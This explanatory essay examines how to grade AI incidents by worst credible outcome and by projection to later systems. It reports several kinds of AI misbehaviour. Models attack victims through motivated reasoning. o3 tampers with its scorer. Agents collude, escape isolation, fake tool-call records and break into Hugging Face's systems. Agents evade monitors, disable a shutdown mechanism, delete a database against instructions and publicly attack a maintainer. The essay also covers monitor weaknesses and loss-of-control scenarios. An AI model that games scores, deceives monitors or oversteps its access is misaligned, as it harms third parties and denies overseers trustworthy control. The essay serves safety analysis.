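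When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. They conclude that it was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task. If so, its belief that the victim was simulated was partly an excuse, and correcting the belief would not reliably prevent the attack. They left Astra out of these experiments because it recognised the simulations too often, so the result may not apply to Astra.

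Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes low scores harder to interpret. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic's later models considered this much more often and attacked far less, which may be because they are safer or because they are better at recognising tests.

Suppose a model never attacks in 500 runs but recognises the test in 400 of them. If only the other 100 runs show how it would behave in real use, its true attack rate could be as high as about 3% (the upper 95% limit). If all 500 counted, the limit would be 0.6%. Even the 100 runs may be unrepresentative if the model failed to recognise the test because they gave it less opportunity to misbehave.

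How often a model appears to recognise a test also depends on how researchers measure it. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, compared with 2% in its reasoning during the task. This gap supports the warning by Summerfield and colleagues that a model's ability to classify a record doesn't prove that it knows it is being tested. The gap also means that a model's failure to classify records correctly doesn't prove that it suspects nothing during a task.

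### From test results to a system card

A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety test results. In its safety overview, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra's cyber ability a level but describes its alignment by comparison with an earlier model.

OpenAI puts Astra at the Critical level under its policy for severe risks. It says that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. This describes what the model could do, so it mostly informs the estimate of harm. Someone has to judge how many systems are "many" and what counts as "well-protected". Like a hospital's highest score, the Critical level triggers a response. OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model, monitored its use of tools and required alignment tests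 before wider internal use.

OpenAI concludes that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", based partly on a simulation built from internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags at severity three or higher for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script to bypass a safeguard on a live system. Whoever set the scale had to decide that both cases belonged at level three or above, although the possible damage depends on whose messages Astra read and which system the safeguard protected.

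Astra therefore did better than Sol in OpenAI's simulation and worse in AISI's. Both results can be correct because the situations were different, but an overall judgment depends on how common each type is. Suppose a share x of real tasks resemble AISI's scenarios and the rest resemble OpenAI's. If an attempted attack counts the same as a flag, Astra misbehaves more often than Sol overall when:

x × (29.2% − 6.3%) > (1 − x) × (0.135% − 0.063%)

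This is true if x is above about 0.3%, or one task in 320. If an attempted supply-chain attack is ten times as bad as the average flagged action, Astra does more harm than Sol when x is above about one in 3,200. These figures assume that the safeguards AISI switched off stay off. With them on, fewer attacks would succeed, and Astra could remain the safer model even if such tasks were more common.

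Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its account of the tests' limitations. It added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

Monitoring is one of the main barriers. OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools in its public products, but it reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers told it to try. Those tests were adversarial, so the grader has to judge how far the results apply to ordinary use.

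The chance that monitoring fails may also depend on why the model misbehaves. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of attacks when the model's reasoning is openly malicious and 50% when it contains a plausible excuse. If 80% of real attacks come with an excuse, the monitor misses 41% overall. A developer who had tested it only on openly malicious reasoning would estimate 5% and so underestimate the expected harm about eightfold.

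## Grading a flaw by what a more capable system would do with it

A flaw in an AI model might become more dangerous over time, because the developer may soon release a more capable model with the same flaw, whereas a confusing medicine label will be about as dangerous next year as it is today. Some people therefore treat a minor failure as a warning about later systems. A grader who followed this reasoning would estimate the harm the same flaw would cause in a more capable system and use that as the potential severity. This resembles grading a near-overrun by imagining a bigger aircraft, except that the bigger aircraft already exists and the grader can look up how many seats it has.

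No aviation, hospital or AI incident scheme appears to have a rule for grading a flaw by what a more capable system would do with it, but the reasoning is common in writing about AI safety. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, uses it in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR had caught OpenAI's o3 model tampering with the code that scored its work, a form of *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). It called the cheating "relatively benign (if annoying)", but thought the bigger risk was that training which rewards cheating could also reward scheming.

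Anthropic (2026) similarly describes one incident as a "real-world warning sign". A maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The attack targeted only one person, so the warning is presumably about what later agents might do.

### What has to be true

The expected harm per task is again q × a × b × H, for situation, behaviour, barriers and harm. If the situation stays equally common, moving from today's system (0) to a later one (1) multiplies the expected harm by:

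(a₁ / a₀) × (b₁ / b₀) × (H₁ / H₀)

The projection rests on three premises: the flaw persists, greater capability widens the harm it can do, and barriers don't improve fast enough to compensate. Suppose the later system could do 100 times as much harm:

| What happens to the flaw and the barriers | Misbehaviour | Barrier failures | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improves | Unchanged | Unchanged | 100 times as high |
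| Both improve somewhat | One fifth | One fifth | 4 times as high |
| The flaw almost disappears | 1/200 | Unchanged | Half |
| The barriers improve greatly | Unchanged | 1/1,000 | One tenth |

In a later, far more capable system, a flaw can be more dangerous even if it is much rarer, but its expected harm can also be lower.

### Whether flaws persist

Whether a flaw persists in a more capable system depends partly on its cause. A more capable system should lose a flaw that comes from misunderstanding the task. METR mentions an older AI that cheated at the computer game CoastRunners without knowing how people meant it to play. But o3 understood what the user wanted. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its cheating plans fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts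 when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

Misalignment and mistakes therefore need different projections. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating why models misbehave, calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. The post lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation, but they stopped once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. In another, the model Kimi K2 Thinking copied test answers into its solution, but stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so. A grader who had assumed a hostile motive in either case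 and projected it onto a stronger system would probably have graded the behaviour too high.

A flaw with a benign explanation can still look dangerous when projected onto a more capable system. The list also includes overly aggressive actions by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic traced to an excessive drive to complete the user's goals. In a more capable agent, the same drive could lead to a break-in even without hostile intent.

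Developers can also train flaws away. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. In AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, Mythos 5.1 attacked 1/200 as often as the older Mythos 5, but each newer OpenAI model attacked more often than the last. How often a flaw appears in later models seems to depend on how the developer trains them as well as on how capable they are.

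A grader should also ask how the developer tried to remove the flaw. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Fixing the loophole in the scoring code does not teach the model to do this. If obvious cheating disappears after a developer penalises it, the grader needs other evidence that the flaw is gone.

### From false scores to a break-in

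The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best test of the projection so far. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to obtain a hidden value called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. About 700 joined the attack.

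According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level control in several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August report says the same. But Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the main motive was to understand the scorer. The agents already knew how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way.

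The evidence for this motive is fairly weak. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the attack's peak. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and many agents may have had more than one reason for wanting other agents' records.

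Either motive fits METR's 2025 description of reward hacking, which covers both tampering with scoring code and finding an existing answer. The interest in the scorer makes the resemblance to o3 closer:

| | o3 in 2025 | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A high score without doing the task | A high score, often on an impossible task |
| Method | Changed the scoring code or found the stored answer | Studied the scorer, tested ways to fake records and broke into other systems |
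| Cooperation | None described | About 1,200 agents shared information and divided up work |
| Main harm | False scores | Unauthorised access to another company's systems |

### Whether it was the same flaw

Reward hacking alone doesn't explain the increase in harm. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI describes as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but trained for persistence and for working with other agents. A grader who had imagined only a more capable o3 could have missed both traits.

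Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help other agents cheat. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this. OpenAI suspects that this cooperation came from training with an official collaboration tool, so it may be a separate flaw that happened to make reward hacking more dangerous.

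The test itself was another cause. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A more capable model might solve some of them honestly and have less reason to cheat. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and greater capability wouldn't help with those.

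The attack also depended on a mistake. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer didn't read the agents' records, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had already worked out. A better-informed system might have cheated without attacking anyone. More capability can therefore sometimes reduce the harm from a flaw.

The best evidence for continuity comes from the research model's training. OpenAI found that cheating increased during the training runs that contributed to the attack. In one task, a model had to recreate a hidden software library. It gained access to where the library was stored, copied the answer and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. This links the attack to reward hacking in training, but it doesn't show that the research model inherited anything from o3. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour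 arose.

Both cases involved reward hacking. On balance, persistence, cooperation and impossible tasks account for much of the difference in scale. Someone predicting in 2025 how o3's flaw would develop could have foreseen that it would become more dangerous, but would probably have missed how. METR thought then that situations where the cheating could cause substantial harm were "rather contrived". It expected the most likely direct problem to be that cheating would make alignment research harder to automate, but thirteen months later a routine test led to a break-in.

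The Hugging Face case is also a biased test, because people remember it because the harm grew. A fairer test would count how many of all the minor flaws reported in a given year led to something worse. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. If four of 44 such flaws led to a worse event within a year, a grader who assumed the same of all 44 would have overestimated the chance elevenfold.

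### Whether barriers keep up

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the incident raises questions about whether companies' safeguards can keep pace with their models. By 26 May, agents were leaving one another messages on Artifactory and using it to reach the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July, Artifactory failed under the agents' activity. OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July with the known weakness blocked, but agents reached the internet again less than two days later.

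This supports the view that barriers can lag behind capability, but OpenAI also ran the agents without barriers it already had, the safeguards in its public products. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software from those products could cut the rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold, which would be enough to cancel a hundredfold rise in harm. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims rest on OpenAI's own tests after the event, when it knew what to look for.

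More capable agents may also weaken the records that monitors and investigators rely on. Wijk and colleagues found signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed. One transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" as the result of a command that should have printed "REAL". OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different logs, but a grader shouldn't treat a clean transcript as proof that an agent behaved well.

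The June alert was serious even without imagining a stronger system. Agents running the research model had already helped take control of Artifactory on 26 June, and the same model drove the attack two weeks later. If the alert had been graded by the worst credible outcome with the existing system, counting Artifactory as a failed barrier, the grade would probably have been high enough to stop the run.

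### When a grade becomes a forecast

An ordinary grade for potential severity covers the system and barriers that existed at the time. A projected grade also depends on what developers will build, how they will train it and which safeguards they will use. Suppose a grader thinks that a later model will misbehave at anywhere from 1/200 of today's rate to the same rate. Barriers might fail at anywhere from a tenth of today's rate to the same rate, and the resulting harm might be 10 to 1,000 times as great. The expected harm could then be anywhere from 1/200 of today's to 1,000 times today's. That 200,000-fold range covers more than five categories on a scale where each category is ten times as severe as the last.

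The grade also depends on how far ahead the grader looks. If the possible harm rises tenfold a year and nothing else changes, a grader looking three years ahead will choose a grade two categories higher than one looking a year ahead. Even if they agree about the flaw and the trend, their grades will be hard to compare unless both recorded the date they had in mind. If they name no capability level, the imagined system also has no clear upper limit.

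New information can also quickly make a projection obsolete. The published explanation of the agents' main motive changed within a month. On 25 July, 12 days after the attack, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. A forecast about that model's successors would then have needed revising, though one about reward hacking in general might still have been useful.

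### Keeping two grades

A record with two separate grades would avoid some of these problems. One grade would describe the system as it was, and the other would describe a system with a named level of capability by a named date. METR's 2025 assessment came close to this, with a mild view of the existing behaviour and a more serious view of the future risk. But it gave no capability level or date for the future risk, so nobody can say whether the forecast was right. A fuller record might have looked like this, with invented probabilities:

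| | System as it was | Future system |
|---|---|---|
| System | o3 in June 2025 | An agent that can find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself, by the end of 2026 |
| Worst credible outcome | A developer relies on a false test score | The agent breaks into another organisation's systems to get a better score |
| Barriers assumed | People check unusually high scores | An isolated test environment, but no live monitoring |
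| Chance of the outcome | 20% within a year | 10% by the end of 2026 |

The capability level should describe what the system can do, because graders can't learn much from a model's name before its release. The record should also list the evidence that the flaw would persist, including whether the behaviour was a mistake. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, and this access would help them gather that evidence.

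Investigators could also test how far the agents would go in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues agreed to leave that question out, but their report contains a few clues. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another vetoed the email as social engineering. But the agents rarely let ethical concerns stop them, and none tried to alert a person. A grader could reasonably expect a stronger version to keep attacking computer systems, but would have less evidence that it would also manipulate people.

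People can check a dated forecast against what happened, which is an advantage over other grades for potential severity. A common method is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 10% forecast in the table would have scored 0.81 after the Hugging Face attack, while a 40% forecast would have scored 0.36. If no such attack had happened by the end of 2026, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16. A company would need many forecasts to tell good judgment from luck.

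Acting on a forecast can make it harder to check. If a developer fixes a flaw because of its high grade and no accident follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the fix may have worked. Graders could give one probability of an accident if the developer fixes the flaw and another if it doesn't, but only one of those conditions will occur, so they couldn't check the other probability.

The two grades should also trigger different decisions. The grade for the existing system should determine whether to stop a test or warn an affected company, while the forecast should influence research and the safeguards for the next model. American hospital guidance uses the worse of a patient's actual and potential harm. Following that rule here would usually mean using the forecast, and investigators could then have to divide their time between minor flaws and real emergencies.

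Graders would have to review both grades as systems change, because an outcome forecast for a more capable system can become credible for a current one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June 2026, concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly already had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. A grader in 2025 might have put that outcome only in the forecast, but for an agent that escaped its test environment in July 2026, it could belong in the grade for the system as it was.

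## Whether the worst credible outcome has a limit for general-purpose AI

Even if a grader considers only the system as it is today, the harm may have no obvious limit. A *general-purpose* AI system can do many kinds of work, so people may use the same model to plan meals, write software and test the security of a computer network.

### Why aviation has a limit

A plane crash can kill only the people on board and those near the crash site. Two people grading the near-overrun with 110 passengers might disagree about whether to assume three deaths or 110, but neither would assume a million. The European scheme's fixed list of accident types narrows the choice further.

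A general-purpose system has no fixed task, location or number of people exposed. The extra insulin dose that Claude added to a prescription could have harmed one patient. But if the grader considers everywhere people use the model, the worst outcome of the same kind of mistake might involve a whole hospital's infusion pumps or a city's electricity supply.

If the worst credible outcome has no limit, the grades can become useless in two ways. Suppose a company has 1,000 reports of AI misbehaviour and can investigate 20. If graders decide that 950 of them could credibly have ended in catastrophe, the company has to choose among those 950 by some other method. If graders instead dismiss any catastrophe that feels far-fetched, the choice of 20 depends on who did the grading.

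### What 272 experts considered credible

One survey shows how easily both problems could arise. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk, including fraud, cyberattacks and loss of privacy. For each type they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. Over three rounds, they could revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymous answers.

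The top level, "catastrophic", includes more than a million deaths or a loss of at least $100 billion. If someone used the experts' average probabilities to grade each type by its worst credible outcome, the number of catastrophic grades would depend heavily on the credibility threshold:

| Credibility threshold | Catastrophic if nobody takes extra precautions | Catastrophic with "pragmatic" precautions |
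|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| 10% | 18 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

At a 5% threshold, all the risks get the same grade. At a 10% threshold with precautions, five risks get a different grade from the rest, but their probabilities are only 11% or 12%. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

The experts also disagreed most about the part of the distribution that this rule uses. Their average severity scores clustered around the middle level, "substantial", but their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe differed sharply. Those estimates may also be too high, because people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

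These probabilities are for whole types of risk over five years, so a grader can't apply them to a single event. Suppose a type of risk has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 10,000 minor failures of that type occur over the same period. If each failure is equally likely to be the one that leads to the catastrophe, each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of doing so. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, none of the 10,000 would be graded catastrophic, although together they carry a 20% risk.

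### The mathematics of a heavy tail

Let S be the number of people an event could harm. Suppose the chance that it harms at least s people is:

P(S ≥ s) = s^(−a), for s of 1 or more

A smaller exponent a means that large harms are more common relative to small ones. If a is 1, harm to at least 1,000 people is a tenth as likely as harm to at least 100. If a is 0.5, it is almost a third as likely. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*.

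Setting s^(−a) equal to the credibility threshold e gives:

worst credible outcome = e^(−1/a)

| Exponent a | Threshold of 1% | Threshold of 0.01% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 100 million | Infinite |

A different threshold could change the outcome by 107 deaths in the near-overrun, but by almost 100 million here if a is 0.5.

Using the mean doesn't avoid the problem. The mean is the area under the curve of P(S ≥ s), and it equals a / (a − 1) if a is above 1. If a is 1, each tenfold range of harm, such as 100 to 1,000 people, adds the same amount to the mean, so the mean grows without limit. If a is below 1, each range adds more than the one before.

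The real mean can't be infinite, because there are only about 8 billion people. But it can still depend heavily on the maximum. If the formula applies up to a maximum of M people, the mean is 1 + ln(M) when a is 1, and 2√M − 1 when a is 0.5:

| Most people the event could harm | Mean if a is 1 | Mean if a is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 5.7 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 62 |
| 8 billion | 23.8 | 179,000 |

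With a maximum of 110, as on the aircraft, the threshold has little effect on the worst credible outcome. If a is 1, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raises the worst credible outcome from 100 to 110. If a is 0.5, the outcome is 110 at both thresholds.

Past events may not be enough to determine the exponent. Suppose a researcher estimates the exponent a from 25 independent events and gets 0.75. The standard error is about 0.75 / √25 = 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.05. At a threshold of 0.01%, the worst credible outcome would then range from about 6,000 people to almost 800 million. Nobody has shown that harm from AI follows this formula, but if the tail is heavy, even graders who use the same threshold and records can reach very different grades.

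### The maximum credible accident

Nuclear regulators had a similar problem, although a reactor has a fixed location and contains a limited amount of radioactive material. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, decided where companies could build reactors partly by considering the "maximum credible accident". The AEC proposed a rule that this accident should not put the public in undue danger.

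An NRC document defines the "maximum credible accident" as the one that would expose the public to at least as much radiation as any other accident that seemed credible during a nuclear plant's lifetime. The document notes that people also called it the "maximum probable" or "maximum hypothetical" accident, although "probable" and "hypothetical" suggest very different standards.

Analysts generally assumed that much of the reactor's core had melted, then calculated the radiation dose outside the plant. The AEC's 1962 rule limited the whole-body dose to 25 rem in two hours for a person at the edge of the exclusion area, the controlled land around the reactor. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) still contained a calculation that assumed hazards as great as those of "any accident considered credible".

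Some people objected early on to basing safety decisions on a single accident. One comment to the AEC suggested that each applicant should list the credible types of accident and identify the worst, but that the decision shouldn't depend on that accident alone.

The limit on harm also turned out to depend on a barrier. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) quotes Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalling that experts had put the consequences of even the worst accident at zero because they counted on the containment building to keep radioactivity in. In 1966, experts reviewing two large reactor designs realised that a melting core might breach the containment. They then had to argue that a severe accident, though possible, was very unlikely.

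But they disagreed widely about how unlikely. One dispute was over whether a reactor might fail to shut down after a common disturbance, such as losing the water supply that carries away heat. All four reactor manufacturers said this wasn't credible, and General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff estimated that shutdown systems failed about one time in 1,000. Outside experts' estimates for the accident ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

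In 1967, the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer objected that regulators chose arbitrarily which accidents to plan for. He proposed considering the probability and consequences of a whole range of accidents. He drew a limit line on a graph of the two that allowed larger releases of radioactive iodine only at lower probabilities. He made the line steeper for the largest releases because he thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

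Farmer's line limits how likely an accident of a given size may be, so assessors don't have to decide whether a large accident is credible. But the line applies to each accident separately, so a plant with many possible accidents just below it could still be dangerous overall.

The AEC later commissioned the engineer Norman Rasmussen to estimate the probability of accidents by combining the failure rates of a reactor's parts. Many experts expected him to confirm that the chance of a meltdown was one in a million. His team's 1974 draft put the overall probability of an accident at one in 17,000, nearly 60 times as high. Most of the risk came from apparently minor events, such as small leaks and human errors, rather than the accidents that planners had focused on. Critics found serious flaws in the calculations, and the NRC partly rejected the study in 1979. But the Three Mile Island accident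 that year involved weaknesses that the study had identified, and regulators began to use its findings.

### Limiting harm to what the agent could reach

The closest AI equivalent to an aircraft's seat count is the set of people and systems an agent could affect. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend restricting where companies use an agent, which tools and resources it has, and what it is permitted to do with them. A grader could use the same information to limit the imagined harm. If an agent could change the records of 5,000 patients at one clinic and nothing else, the grader would consider harm to at most 5,000 patients.

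Such a limit holds only as long as the restrictions do, as with the reactor's containment. A grader can rely on it only if the chance of the agent getting past the restrictions is below the credibility threshold. For example, if an agent escapes from its isolated environment in one run out of 10,000, the grader can ignore harm outside that environment at a threshold of 1 in 1,000, but not at 1 in 100,000.

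Written instructions often won't be enough to keep an agent within bounds. Agents went outside the exercise in 8% of AISI's July 2026 runs, so a grader with a 5% threshold couldn't have assumed they would stay inside the exercise. Stix and colleagues add that future systems might manipulate users into giving them more access. The grader should therefore count the access an agent has and any further access it has a credible chance of getting.

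The grader might limit the worst credible outcome further by counting only the harm that would occur within a set time, such as the first 24 hours, if the company is confident that it could stop the agent by then. This works well when harm builds up steadily. But if malicious code doubles the number of infected computers every hour, one infection becomes 64 after six hours and could become almost 17 million after 24, so the choice of time window would determine the grade.

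A time window also leaves out slow harms. Stix and colleagues say loss of control over AI could be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can identify when people lost control. A grader who looked only at the first day might miss it.

### Choosing from a list of scenarios

AI researchers don't yet have a list comparable to aviation's accident types. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The other eight included engineered pandemics, a war and failures of essential infrastructure.

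Stix and colleagues use these scenarios to define three grades. *Deviation* covers harm below about $1.4 billion that people can contain fairly easily. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can eventually contain, and *strict loss of control* covers permanent catastrophes such as extinction.

These grades separate extinction from lesser disasters but don't distinguish between everyday failures. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite an instruction not to change anything, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Both count as deviations, although the database was probably worth far more than the purchase. A grader who insisted on choosing one of the 12 scenarios would overstate both failures, because even the least expensive scenario costs $30 billion.

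The graph that Stix and colleagues use to compare the scenarios is more useful for sorting. Its logarithmic scale runs from 0 for a $1 loss to 100 for a $550 trillion loss. A $1 million loss would score 41, the $1.4 billion boundary scores 62, and the cheapest scenario scores 71. The graph has one axis for severity and another for persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop. But they used the same cost estimate for both, so persistence adds no information to the score.

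The scale in the expert survey has more grades for ordinary events:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | None, but possibly severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

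After a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the minimum loss for a catastrophe (level 5) from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They did not raise the upper limit of level 4 to match, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. Level 5, the top level, also puts two million deaths in the same category as human extinction.

The survey's scale also covers harms that are hard to compare with deaths or money. A permanent authoritarian takeover is at level 5, the same level as the loss of more than a million lives, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Two graders could therefore agree on a level without agreeing on how bad the outcome would be.

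### A separate flag for catastrophe

An organisation can limit the main grade and record the possibility of a catastrophe separately. The nuclear siting rules are a precedent. The AEC recognised that accidents worse than its assumed upper limit were "conceivable, although highly improbable", so it also required a minimum distance between a reactor and the nearest large population centre, where protecting everyone might be impossible.

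A flag for AI would need a demanding test, because nearly every event might qualify if the grader only had to say whether a catastrophe was possible. A better test would be whether the event showed that a barrier against catastrophe had failed. The grader would name the barrier, describe how its failure could lead to a catastrophe and give a rough probability, such as between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

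With the survey's scale and a limit based on what the agent could reach, four events might get these grades:

| Event | Limit on the harm | Grade | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's extra insulin dose | One patient | Substantial, if it could have killed the patient | No |
| Operator's purchase | The user's available money | Negligible, if under $10,000 | No |
| Deletion of a company's database | Losses to the company and its customers | Minor at $500,000, substantial at $5 million | No, unless the agent got around a security control |
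| Attack on Hugging Face | Systems the agents could enter, and their users | Severe, if losses could have exceeded $100 million | Yes, because the agents escaped isolation and worked together |

The losses in the last two rows are guesses, so graders could still disagree about them. But graders could check which systems the agents had access to, whereas they have no similar way to check whether a shopping mistake could eventually lead to a disaster.

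The organisation would also need to state the credibility threshold for the main grade. The FAA's floor of 1 in 100 billion would be far too low for choosing one outcome. AEC staff informally aimed for a probability of 1 in a million for a major accident and 1 in 10 million for any single way of causing one. They had no practical way to verify such figures, because showing with 95% confidence that an accident happens less than once in 10 million reactor-years would take about 30 million reactor-years without one, or 30,000 years with 1,000 reactors.

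AI developers can collect evidence faster. If a model does a billion tasks a year and every serious failure is visible, a serious failure rate of 1 in 10 million would produce about 100 such failures a year. But those tasks would provide little evidence about situations the model had never encountered, and developers might not notice the failures that mattered most.

### The case against a limit

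A limit leaves out the part of the distribution that may account for most of the expected harm. In the heavy-tail example, suppose the grader considers harm to at most 1,000 people but the true maximum is 8 billion. If a is 1, the mean is 7.9 with the grader's limit and 23.8 with the true maximum, so the limit leaves out two-thirds of the expected harm. If a is 0.5, it leaves out more than 99.9%.

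Small failures can also lead to large ones. Stix and colleagues warn that a scenario can cascade from one of their grades to the next, and that some contained failures may be early signs of something worse. Rasmussen's study found the same kind of problem in reactors, where small leaks mattered more than the dramatic accidents, so grading a leak only by the water it could spill would have missed the danger.

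An official limit can also discourage people from studying worse outcomes. After the debate about melting cores, an AEC task force endorsed making the emergency cooling system so reliable that a meltdown would not be credible. The AEC then shifted its research from molten cores to testing the cooling system. An industry group argued that research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

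Companies would have a similar incentive if they could set their own limits. A developer that claimed its agent couldn't escape a test environment would get lower grades and have fewer events to investigate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, so a grade based on that assumption would have excluded the attack on Hugging Face.

These are strong reasons not to use a limited grade alone, and to require action when an event is flagged. A company could require someone outside the team that runs the agent to review every flagged event, even those with a low main grade. The reviewer should also look at flagged events together, since many small chances of catastrophe can add up to a serious risk.
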